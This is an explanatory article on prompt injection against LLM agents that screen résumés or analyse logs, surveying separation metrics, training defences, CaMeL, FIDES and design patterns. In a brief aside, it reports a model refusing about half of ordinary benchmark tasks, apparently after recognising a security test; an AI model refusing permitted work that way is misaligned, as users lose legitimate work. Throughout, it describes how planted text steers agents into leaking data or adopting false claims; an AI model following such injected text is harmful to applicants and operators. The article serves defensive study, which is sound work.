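Before a language model processes a prompt, software divides the text into tokens and converts each one into a long list of numbers called an embedding. An ordinary model has one embedding for each token, so the word "approve" enters the model as the same numbers whether it appears in an employer's instructions or an applicant has hidden it at the foot of a résumé. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues point out in *ASIDE* (2025) that the model has to infer from the context which words to act on and which only to process.

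Chat models receive prompts in a template, in which developers use special tokens to mark where the system message, the user's message and a tool's output begin and end. But these markers are part of the same sequence as the text they separate, and the model learned what they mean from examples. When it predicts the next token, it can draw on all the earlier text, on either side of a marker. Text that merely sounds authoritative can therefore outweigh the markers, as Ye and colleagues found.

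The training that makes chat models useful adds to the problem, because it teaches them to carry out requests anywhere in the input. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that involves no attacker. The researchers set up a small model as an email assistant, told it never to act on requests found in emails, and asked it for a summary. One email asked its recipient to confirm receipt, and the model issued a command to send the confirmation.

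### What a parameterised query does

Suppose a website looks up customers by name. With a parameterised query, the developer sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name. The database determines which operation to perform before it processes the name, and then only compares the name with those it has stored. If a visitor types a database command into the form, the database searches for a customer whose name matches that text.

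This protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Processors do something similar when they mark an area of memory as data and block anything stored there from running.

A language model processes the operator's instruction and the résumé together, so text in the résumé can change how the model follows the instruction. David C therefore thinks it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. Detecting attacks, training models to prioritise instructions and labelling the data can all help, but they add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

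David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with little access tricks into using its greater access on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of such tricks and the damage they do, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

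The history of SQL injection is not encouraging either. David C notes that attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them, because so many websites had come to rely on databases without protecting against them.

A parameterised query stops a visitor's text from becoming a command, but the database will still store an invented qualification, so the comparison can also make SQL look safer than it is. A language model with an equally strict boundary between data and instructions would still be vulnerable to false claims in a résumé.

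### Data that ought to change the answer

An operator can't require that the data have no effect on the model, because a résumé has to influence the model's verdict. A résumé may also legitimately praise its author. A log may legitimately recommend a fix, and some of LogJack's harmless records listed repairs that engineers had made.

The operator's wishes are harder to specify. "Ten years of Python" should raise the score, while "rank this candidate first" should not, although the applicant wrote both to get a better score. "A previous manager ranked this candidate first" falls between them. It gives no order, but it is fair evidence only if it is true and a recruiter can see it. The model can't determine either from the extracted text.

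This problem is harder for agents that repair software, because they are supposed to follow good advice in logs. A rule against acting on anything in a log would block genuine fixes as well as an attacker's instructions. The difference between them is who wrote the line, and logs often don't record that.

### A measure of separation

Zverev and colleagues' 2024 paper defines separation by comparing what a model does with the same sentence in two places. The model *g* receives an instruction *s* and some data *d*. The researchers add a short request *x*, called the probe, to one or the other, and compare the outputs:

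sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

D measures how much the two distributions of outputs differ, and E is the average over many combinations of instruction, data and probe. If the model joined its two inputs and ignored the boundary between them, the outputs would be identical and the score would be zero. A model that treated the probe as a request only when it appeared in the instruction would get a high score.

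Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, since the number of possible outputs is too large. The researchers therefore chose probes with one-word answers that would be unlikely to appear otherwise. In one test, the model has to judge the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the question.

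The practical score is the share of cases in which the model does not answer a probe placed in the data, counting only cases in which it answers the same probe placed in the instruction. A separate utility score is the share of all probes placed in the instruction that the model answers.

Without special measures, nine models of that period had separation scores between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 tests. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones in the same family, perhaps because they were better at doing both tasks at once. The table gives averages for the seven open models.

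| Measure taken | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best hand-written prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Computer-optimised prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Retraining | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Retraining nearly solved the problem as measured, but it also made the models worse at following legitimate requests. Llama 2 7B answered 83.3% of the probes in its instructions before retraining and only 16.5% after. Its separation score of 93.3% is therefore based on the small share of probes it still answered.

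A good prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3% without reducing its utility. GPT-4 had helped write the test material, which may have given it an advantage. Even at 95.3%, it answered a probe in the data roughly 400 times.

Neither score measures how well a model uses its data. A screening model that ignored every résumé could score 100% on both, because it would answer all the probes in its instructions and none in the résumés. The scores also don't cover false content, such as a hidden list of skills, because it contains no request for the model to answer. They are a good test of whether a model confuses data with instructions, but an employer would need other tests for these two problems.

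### Ranking the sources of instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Real operating systems give programs different levels of access, and the paper proposes that models should similarly follow the more trusted source when two instructions conflict.

The training starts with artificial prompts in which instructions from different levels conflict. The developers train the model on examples of the right response, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the original version had three levels and used GPT-3.5.

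The 2026 paper extends the method to five levels to match the larger number of sources in current products. It also penalizes more serious violations more heavily in training, so a tool's output that overrides the platform's safety rules is penalized more than a violation lower in the hierarchy. Five levels produce ten possible pairs of conflicting sources, compared with three pairs for three levels, so training and testing have to cover many more conflicts.

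Ranking instructions only helps when they conflict. A résumé that tells the model to ignore the employer's criteria conflicts with the employer's instruction. The false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted did not conflict with any instruction, so a model could follow the ranking perfectly and still adopt them.

### Separate channels

In *StruQ* (2024), an application supplies the prompt and the data separately instead of as one block of text. A program called the front end then puts them into a fixed format with reserved markers around each part. The researchers start with a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions and train it to follow only those in the prompt part.

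In one respect, the front end works like a parameterised query. If it is well written, nothing in a résumé can produce a real marker and move the rest of the text into the trusted part. But the model still has to follow the markers, which it only learns to do in training. An attacker can also write text that resembles a marker, and a model may treat it as real.

Models trained with StruQ resisted a wide range of attacks written by people, with little loss of usefulness. StruQ also improved security against attacks that a computer had optimised for the particular model, but did not make the models safe from them. The method relies on the application to put each text in the right part of the input. This is easy for a résumé, which arrives as a file from outside, but harder for a log line, which mixes the company's words with a stranger's.

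### Learning which answer to prefer

*SecAlign* (2024) builds on separate channels and trains the model on pairs of answers. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and corrects a serious flaw in it.

Each training example starts with an ordinary task, such as giving a recipe for a named dish. The data says "omelette", and the researchers add an unrelated request, such as a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is the omelette recipe. The rejected answer is about yoga. Training then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, the loss:

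L = −log σ( β log[π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*)] )

Here *x* is the whole prompt, *y*₁ the preferred answer and *y*₂ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability for a frozen copy of the original. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to differences between the two models. At the start the models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model in training becomes more likely than the original to give the recipe and less likely to give the answer about yoga.

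SecAlign's training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, and Chen and colleagues found that the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, which follows a long system message. When a user asked the retrained model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, the model returned nothing.

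They corrected this by putting about half of the planted requests at the start of the data. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test agents that use tools, and WASP tests agents that navigate websites.

| Test | Original model | Planted request always last | Position varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| WASP tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
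| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent attacks that succeeded | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |

The agent in the middle column has the best security figures but is nearly useless. An agent that does nothing can't do what an attacker wants, so an attack success rate of 0% means little unless the developer also reports how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. The 84.5% is surprisingly high, well above the original model's score with no attack under way, so the training evidently changed more than the model's resistance to injection.

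Chen and colleagues also used the original model's own answers as training examples. When they used GPT-5's answers instead, InjecAgent attacks succeeded 28.5% of the time. They think the model then partly learns to imitate GPT-5's style instead of learning which request to follow.

The method adds no overhead when the model runs, and it carried over to agents even though the training examples were ordinary questions and tasks. But in all those examples the planted text asks for something unrelated and the right response is to ignore it, so the model gets no practice with false evidence about the question it is supposed to answer. Mu and colleagues' résumé experiment suggests that this lack of practice matters, since a model retrained to recognise unrelated instructions still often accepted false job requirements.

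### Marking every token

ASIDE gives a word a different embedding when it appears in data. The developer's software labels each token as instruction or data, and the model's first step rotates the embeddings of the data tokens by 90 degrees.

The rotation works on the numbers in pairs, so (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The rotated embedding has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it, because *a*(−*b*) + *b*(*a*) = 0. "Approve" in a résumé and "approve" in the employer's instruction therefore enter the model as clearly different numbers. An applicant can't undo this by imitating a marker, because the rotation depends on where the text came from, not what it says.

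Developers can add the rotation to an existing model and then retrain it on ordinary instructions and answers. The 2025 study did this with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using training data that contained no attacks. Their separation scores were between 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) and 44.1 points (Mistral 7B) higher than those of the same models trained with ordinary markers and a warning in the prompt, and their usefulness hardly changed.

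Attacks succeeded less often, but successful ones were by no means rare. Averaged over the models, the success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests and from 45% to 36% on another. ASIDE reliably marks which words are data, but the model still has to learn what to do with that information, whereas a processor does not run memory marked as data.

ASIDE nevertheless weakens one part of David C's argument, which is about models that make no inherent distinction between instructions and data, by showing that a developer can build the distinction in. But nobody has shown how to make a model apply the distinction every time and still use the data properly.

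Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE only on single questions and answers, with the role of each token fixed in advance. An agent works through many steps and may have to recognize that some text in a file contains instructions from its user. The researchers leave such cases to later work.

### What developers now report

System cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's tests, contain the most recent figures. The most detailed is Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which covers coding, other tool use, operating a computer through its screen, and web browsing.

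One test uses 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, drawn from public competitions that the security company Gray Swan organises. The attacks try to make an agent leak private data, delete files, compromise a system or spend money. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

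Anthropic also reports tests with attackers that had practised on the scenarios. In the coding and computer use tests, automated attackers from Gray Swan made 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test used attacks first developed against an older Claude model, with ten attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' reasoning switched on.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5.1 with added safeguards |
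|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.68% | 0.3% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% | 12.80% |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.18% | 2.25% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 2.09% | 0.28% | 0% |

The added safeguards are programs outside the model that look for injected text and, in the browser test, also block dangerous actions.

All the successful attacks behind Fable 5.1's 56.87% were against an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's software passes requests that look related to hacking to Opus 4.8, which received about 64% of the requests in that test. Opus 4.8 must therefore have failed on nearly 90% of the requests it received, while Fable 5.1 itself failed on none of 2,826. These results are not directly comparable, because the software had sent the requests that looked most like hacking to Opus 4.8, and nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have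 handled them. For a customer, 56.87% is the relevant figure without safeguards, because the product includes the switch to the older model.

The more expensive models were not always safer. Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate of the three in both coding tests and in web browsing. Switching off reasoning roughly doubled Sonnet 5's rate against the stronger attacker, to 40.30%, but slightly lowered Opus 5's. A company that changes this setting to save money should repeat its security tests.

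OpenAI's figures come from a 3 August update to its GPT-5.6 card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in files, web pages and other tool results succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the version. Attacks typed directly to the model succeeded only about 0.05% of the time against one version. OpenAI generated these direct attacks with a model trained to find such weaknesses. Its figures are not comparable with Anthropic's because the companies used different attackers and tasks.

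The figures above describe models from the summer and early autumn, and both companies have since released newer ones. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, matched or beat Opus 5 on all its injection tests, though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to the 5.1 models on 9 November, and OpenAI has released GPT-6.

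### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more often than fixed tests suggest. Google DeepMind (2025) therefore called for continuous, adaptive testing, and Anthropic warns in its card that fixed collections of known attacks can give false reassurance.

Attack success rates against Opus 5 varied widely between tests. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's collection. Anthropic's September card, which reported on nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks from the collection, put the figure at 4.8%. Against the stronger coding attacker, more than nine attempts in ten succeeded. These tests differ in more than the attacker, but the July figure alone would have given a buyer a very incomplete picture of the risk.

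In the July results, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, which led to some optimism. A headline in The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved injection through the browser, and Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), called the model "our least prompt injectable model yet". In a newer browser test in September, attacks again failed every time with Anthropic's full safeguards. Without them, attacks on Opus 5 worked in 7 of 110 scenarios, so some of the protection comes from the software around the model.

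Models have still improved much in some settings. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 a single attack on Opus 4.6 through a computer's screen worked 17.8% of the time, and that 78.6% of attackers succeeded within 200 attempts. Seven months later, Fable 5.1 failed on two of 2,800 attempts in a similar setting. The same February card reported a 0% attack success rate for Opus 4.6 in coding. The much higher figures for later models are probably due more to a better attacker than to weaker models.

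These results only partly answer David C's argument. They show that training and safeguards can make attacks much harder, which David C also recommends trying to do. But unlike a parameterised query, they give no reason to expect that the next attack will also fail.

Gray Swan's automated attackers had also practised on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker rarely knows how a company has set up its system. With safeguards, the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.80% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The rate for a single attempt is more relevant to hiring, because an applicant usually submits one résumé per vacancy. Someone attacking a log can send hundreds of requests, although they may not learn which ones worked, and each one may attract attention.

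For résumé screening and log analysis, the larger limitation is that the cards don't measure how often false information misleads a model. Anthropic measures how often an attacker gets a model to follow an injected instruction, and the Gray Swan collection covers harmful actions such as deleting data. A model that moves a candidate up because of invented experience, or closes an alert because of a false maintenance notice, has neither followed an instruction nor taken that kind of action, so it could make both mistakes regularly and still have an excellent score.

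## Agent designs that limit what a résumé or log entry can change

Training reduces the chance that injected text will fool a model but doesn't eliminate it. Some developers therefore assume that the model will sometimes do what an attacker wants, and limit the consequences with ordinary software that applies the same rules whatever the model outputs.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set a strict standard for such designs. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they recommend agents that do one kind of job. They describe six designs:

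- **Action selector.** The model picks from a list of prepared commands and never sees the results.
- **Plan, then execute.** The model chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside data.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model call reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A further step combines the answers.
- **Two models.** One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools.
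- **Code, then execute.** The model writes a program for the whole task, which then runs on the untrusted data.
- **Context minimisation.** Software deletes the user's request from the prompt once the model has acted on it, so that it can't influence later answers.

An action selector could turn an engineer's question into one of 20 prepared log searches and display the results without the model reading them. Text in the log then couldn't influence the model, but the model couldn't summarise the log. Designs that let a model read the data are more useful but protect less. With a fixed plan, for example, an assistant told to email today's schedule to a manager will email only the manager, but instructions planted in a calendar entry can still change what the schedule says.

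Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss ten applications, including résumé screening, but give no measurements of security or usefulness. Those come from studies of particular systems.

### A planner that never sees the file

Willison (2023) proposed a two-model design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

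Suppose a recruiter asks for a summary of the latest application. The privileged model first instructs the controller to fetch the file and store it under a name such as VAR1. Its next instruction is to summarize VAR1, so the controller gets a summary from the quarantined model and stores it as VAR2. Its last instruction is to display VAR2. The privileged model receives only the names, so nothing in the application can cause it to use another tool.

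Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

The protection works only if the controller never passes untrusted text to the privileged model and the user never pastes any into a request. Willison called the design "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, makes assistants less pleasant to use, and fails if a developer makes one mistake in the controller.

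The design also doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data that the quarantined model extracts. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can add text to the notes can get it to return a different one. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker without ever seeing the address.

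### Fixing the plan and tracking the data

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how Google DeepMind's CaMeL closes this gap. Before any untrusted data arrives, a planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and calls a second model, which has no tools, whenever the program needs a fact from a document.

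The interpreter also tags every value with its source and who may read it, as described in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL with checks on the plan before it runs. When the program derives one value from another, the tags carry over. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy and allows or denies the call. Bob's supposed address would carry a tag showing that it came from the meeting notes, so the policy could require the user to approve it.

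CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program, but the text can still influence which existing steps run. Researchers call this branch steering. If a program closes an alert when the second model answers "maintenance" and otherwise sends it to an analyst, an attacker can keep the alert from the analyst just by getting the model to give that answer.

The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler et al. (2026) asked three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. CaMeL protected each one separately, but the coordinator copied text from the database into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as trusted. As a result, an injection in the database made the messaging agent send the applicants'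 details to an outside address.

The multi-CaMeL design sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, much as a parameterised query does for a database. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests of five models, with 949 attacks on each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL.

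The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Model | Industrial tasks, no CaMeL | Industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL | Office, banking and travel tasks, no CaMeL | Office, banking and travel tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
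| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

Fable 5's figures in the last two columns leave out the 52 of 97 tasks that it refused even without an attack. It may have refused them because it recognised the benchmark as a security test.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each lost about 20 percentage points on one of the two sets of tasks, so Peters-Gill and colleagues seem generous in describing the performance loss as modest for the strongest models. The loss shrinks as models improve, so newer ones may lose less. Most failures occurred because the agent needed a step it could identify only after reading some data. This is a serious problem for log analysis, because an engineer often can't tell what to check next before reading the first error.

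GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on this test adding CaMeL made it considerably less useful with no measured gain in security. CaMeL would improve security against stronger attackers. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own automated attacker consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

The experiments also ran without any policies on the tags, so they measure how much a fixed plan hinders the agent, but not how much blocking tool calls would. The company has to write and maintain those policies, and the interpreter has to track every dependency correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreter can miss some, which could let untrusted data pass as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python, such as its error handling, make strong guarantees hard to prove.

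### Labels for writers and readers

Information-flow control is an older security technique that labels data and restricts where it can go. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft apply it to agents in their system, FIDES.

One label lists everyone who could have written a piece of data, and another lists everyone who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

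writers(*xy*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A failed login entry contains a time from the server and a username from a visitor, so the server and the visitor both count as possible writers of the whole entry. If analysts and engineers may read one record, and analysts and auditors may read another, only analysts may read a summary of both.

FIDES then applies two main rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if everything that influenced the decision came from a trusted source, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. Under the first rule, an ordinary agent could do very little after reading one username typed by a stranger. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted values from the planning model, which receives the server's fields and a placeholder for the username. The planning model can query an isolated model about the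 hidden value and restrict the form of the answer. A policy might accept a yes-or-no answer, because one bit is too little to contain a command.

The guarantee covers direct transfers of data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that it ignores what an observer can learn from which steps the agent chooses. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a stricter rule would block too much useful work.

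In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without the rules, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With the rules, none succeeded against either agent. The rules therefore provided the security, while hiding the untrusted values helped the agent complete more tasks under them. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
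|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would instead compare it with the unprotected agent, which completed 84.3% of tasks against FIDES's 50.0%. Some of the lost tasks were ones the rules ought to block, such as following a file's instruction to make a bank transaction. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

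The security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels were certain to cover those attacks. A company has to label its fields without knowing which ones an attacker will use.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of label explosion, in which every piece of data eventually carries every label and the labels become useless. *Sightline* (November 2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the others. Under a FIDES-style rule, it blocked all 34 attack calls, but with so small a sample the true miss rate could still be as high as 8% (0.92^34 ≈ 0.06). Sightline's estimates can also be wrong, so a company that uses them loses some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

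*Language-Based Agent Control* relaxes the two-model design in another way. It lets the model that handles untrusted data use tools, but restricts those tools once the model has read that data.

### A résumé screener

The simplest screener in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case study puts the employer's request, the job requirements and all the résumés into one prompt, so a hidden sentence in one résumé can affect how the model treats the others. An applicant might use such a sentence to tell the model to praise them, or to ignore everyone who worked for a particular company.

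In a safer design, a model reads one résumé at a time and fills in a form. It might give years of relevant experience as a number, choose the candidate's highest degree from a list, and answer yes or no for each required skill. Software rejects any answer that doesn't fit the form. An ordinary program then scores the answers using weights the employer has chosen and sorts the candidates.

| What text in one résumé could do | One prompt for everyone | Separate files and fixed fields |
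|---|---|---|
| Raise its author's score | Yes | Yes, up to the maximum for each field |
| Make the model mark down a rival | Yes | No |
| Change the job requirements | Yes | No, because the program holds them |
| Write part of the recruiter's report | Yes | No, because the form has no free text |
| Reveal another applicant's details | Yes | No |

Suppose 200 people apply and the employer interviews ten. If the model reduces each résumé to fixed fields, one dishonest applicant can displace only one other person, whereas one résumé could in principle change the whole shortlist if the model reads them all in a single prompt.

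Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would also let the isolated model score each résumé. Having it record only facts is probably safer, because scoring requires it to judge how well the candidate meets the requirements. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, a false notice that the employer had relaxed the requirements usually worked best. Such a notice should have much less effect on a model that records only whether a résumé mentions Python.

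Injected text can still make the entries in fixed fields false, however. Akdemir and Levy's screener also gave each criterion only a label from a fixed set, and injections still raised some of the labels.

Recruiters may want an explanation as well as a ranking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a privileged model use the recruiter's request and the job advertisement to write a sentence with gaps for the facts. The sentence might give the difference in years of experience between two candidates, which a program then calculates from the forms. This prevents applicants from writing the explanation, but they can still falsify the number in it.

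The form can also disadvantage honest applicants. Someone with an unusual career may have strengths that fit none of its fields, and a badly chosen field will affect every applicant in the same way. An employer could check for these problems before using the design by having recruiters read a sample of the résumés it ranks low.

### Reading the page image

If a model fills in a form from a résumé's text layer, the form will still include any hidden list of skills. The employer can remove most hidden text by turning each page into an image and giving the model only the image. The employer then doesn't have to decide who hid the text or why, as it would with a hidden-text detector. An applicant whose template contained a forgotten keyword list is neither rewarded nor accused of cheating. The recruiter can also check every field against the same page the model read.

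Images take longer to process than text, but at the price of the image comparison in the hireEZ study, 200 applications would cost only $2.60. Misreading is the bigger practical concern, since a wrong date could erase several years of an applicant's experience. The employer could let applicants review and correct the completed form.

Visible content can also mislead a model. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan but could still use fake buttons to steer the agent along a branch already in the plan. A false claim in plain view on a résumé can similarly influence an AI screener, though the recruiter can see it.

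### A log agent

Suppose a company asks an agent to investigate errors in its online shop. In the riskier design, the agent reads the logs and can run any command that its account allows. If text planted in the logs gives a false cause for the errors and a harmful fix, the agent can install an attacker's program or weaken a security setting before anyone sees the diagnosis.

A safer design starts from least privilege, the rule that each program should have only the access its job requires. The agent gets an account that can read the shop's logs and performance data but can't change anything, read stored passwords or contact outside websites. The last two restrictions matter because an agent that can only read may still leak what it reads.

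Blocking individual commands may not prevent harm, because an injection can combine the commands that are still allowed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that is only allowed to search for files and move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. The researchers recommend giving agents purpose-built tools with as few side effects as possible, instead of standard system commands.

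When the agent finds a likely cause, it proposes a repair from a fixed list, such as restarting a program, adding disk space or returning to the last approved release. The list leaves out installing new software and weakening security settings, which Pasquini and colleagues' planted text recommended. An engineer sees the exact change and the log entries behind it. If the engineer approves, a separate program makes the change with its own credentials. The approval should cover only that change and work only once. Faults that need a repair not on the list go to an engineer.

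The engineer also needs to know who wrote each part of an entry. The company's software should attach this information when it fetches the entry, because an attacker can forge a label inside the text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it solved the problem.

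Labels can also disappear when an agent condenses its notes. The same paper reports that claims lost the restrictions attached to their sources in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. A stranger's guess about the cause of an error could then appear as an established fact. Storing a label with each memory stopped the resulting unauthorised actions.

A model can answer questions about a log without reading most of it. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) describes Sieve, a system that gives a model the analyst's question, some sample lines and, optionally, a list of the log's message formats. The model writes a program to answer the question, and the program searches the full log without access to the network or other files. On complex questions, Sieve had an error rate of 10%, compared with 34% for the kind of script an analyst might write in under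 ten minutes.

Luo and colleagues designed Sieve to save analysts' time, but it also limits what planted text can do. A sentence in a username can't make an ordinary program miscount failed logins, though it could still influence the model if it appeared among the sample lines. A company could reduce that risk by replacing outsiders' text in the samples with neutral labels, as AIOpsShield does.

### The cost of approvals

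Requiring approval makes an engineer responsible for catching bad repairs. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. In 2025 he noted that even the security researcher Troy Hunt had fallen for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that experts often ignore useful advice from software, while other people rely on it too much.

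For example, if an agent proposed 40 changes a day and each took three minutes to check, an engineer would spend two hours a day on approvals. If one proposal in 1,000 came from an attacker, the engineer would see a malicious one about every 25 days, and few people would still be reading carefully after approving hundreds of good ones.

The company could let the agent make changes that are easy to undo without approval. If 34 of the 40 proposals are simple restarts, the engineer has six left to check, which takes 18 minutes. An attacker could then trigger restarts, so the company should also limit how many the agent can make in an hour. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites another approach, in which the agent plans around untrusted data so that fewer steps need approval.

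Neither Costa and colleagues nor Peters-Gill and colleagues tested how well people review an agent's requests. A company could measure this by occasionally adding harmless but clearly wrong requests and counting how many its engineers approve. It would need to record each approval with the time and the evidence the engineer was shown, which existing agent logs rarely do.

### When a permitted answer is wrong

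These designs restrict an agent's actions much better than they protect its judgements. FIDES can treat a yes-or-no answer as safe because it is too short to contain a command. But an attacker may only need to change the answer to a question such as "Is this login part of an attack?" or "Does this candidate know Python?"

Costa and colleagues did not count an attack as successful if it changed only the text the agent produced, without affecting its actions or leaking data. That makes sense for an agent that sends email or moves money, but a log summariser produces only text, so their count would exclude an attack that changed its summary. They mention a stricter policy that would also require the contents of each tool call to come from trusted sources, but a résumé screener under that policy couldn't use anything an applicant had written.

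The best remedy is to check important claims against evidence the attacker didn't write. An employer can confirm a degree with the university or set a short skills test. A company can check a claim of planned maintenance against its own schedule. Labels can show that two log entries repeat the same visitor's text and so count as one source. Checking every claim would be expensive, so employers could check only the people they intend to interview.

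Human review is most useful near a cut-off. Suppose a screener scores candidates out of 100, the last of ten interview places goes to someone with 70, and no single field is worth more than 8 points. One false field can get a candidate an interview only if their honest score was between 62 and 69, and their new score will be between 70 and 77. A recruiter who reads the résumés of everyone between 62 and 77 will therefore see the candidates who could have got an interview with one false claim and the people they may have displaced.

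An applicant who falsifies several fields can score well above that range, so the employer also has to check the highest scorers. It should do this before rejecting anyone, so that an honest candidate can take any place that becomes free.

A security team can do the same with alerts that score just below the level at which an analyst sees them. A convincing excuse may push an alert's score much lower, so analysts would still need to check some closed alerts at random.
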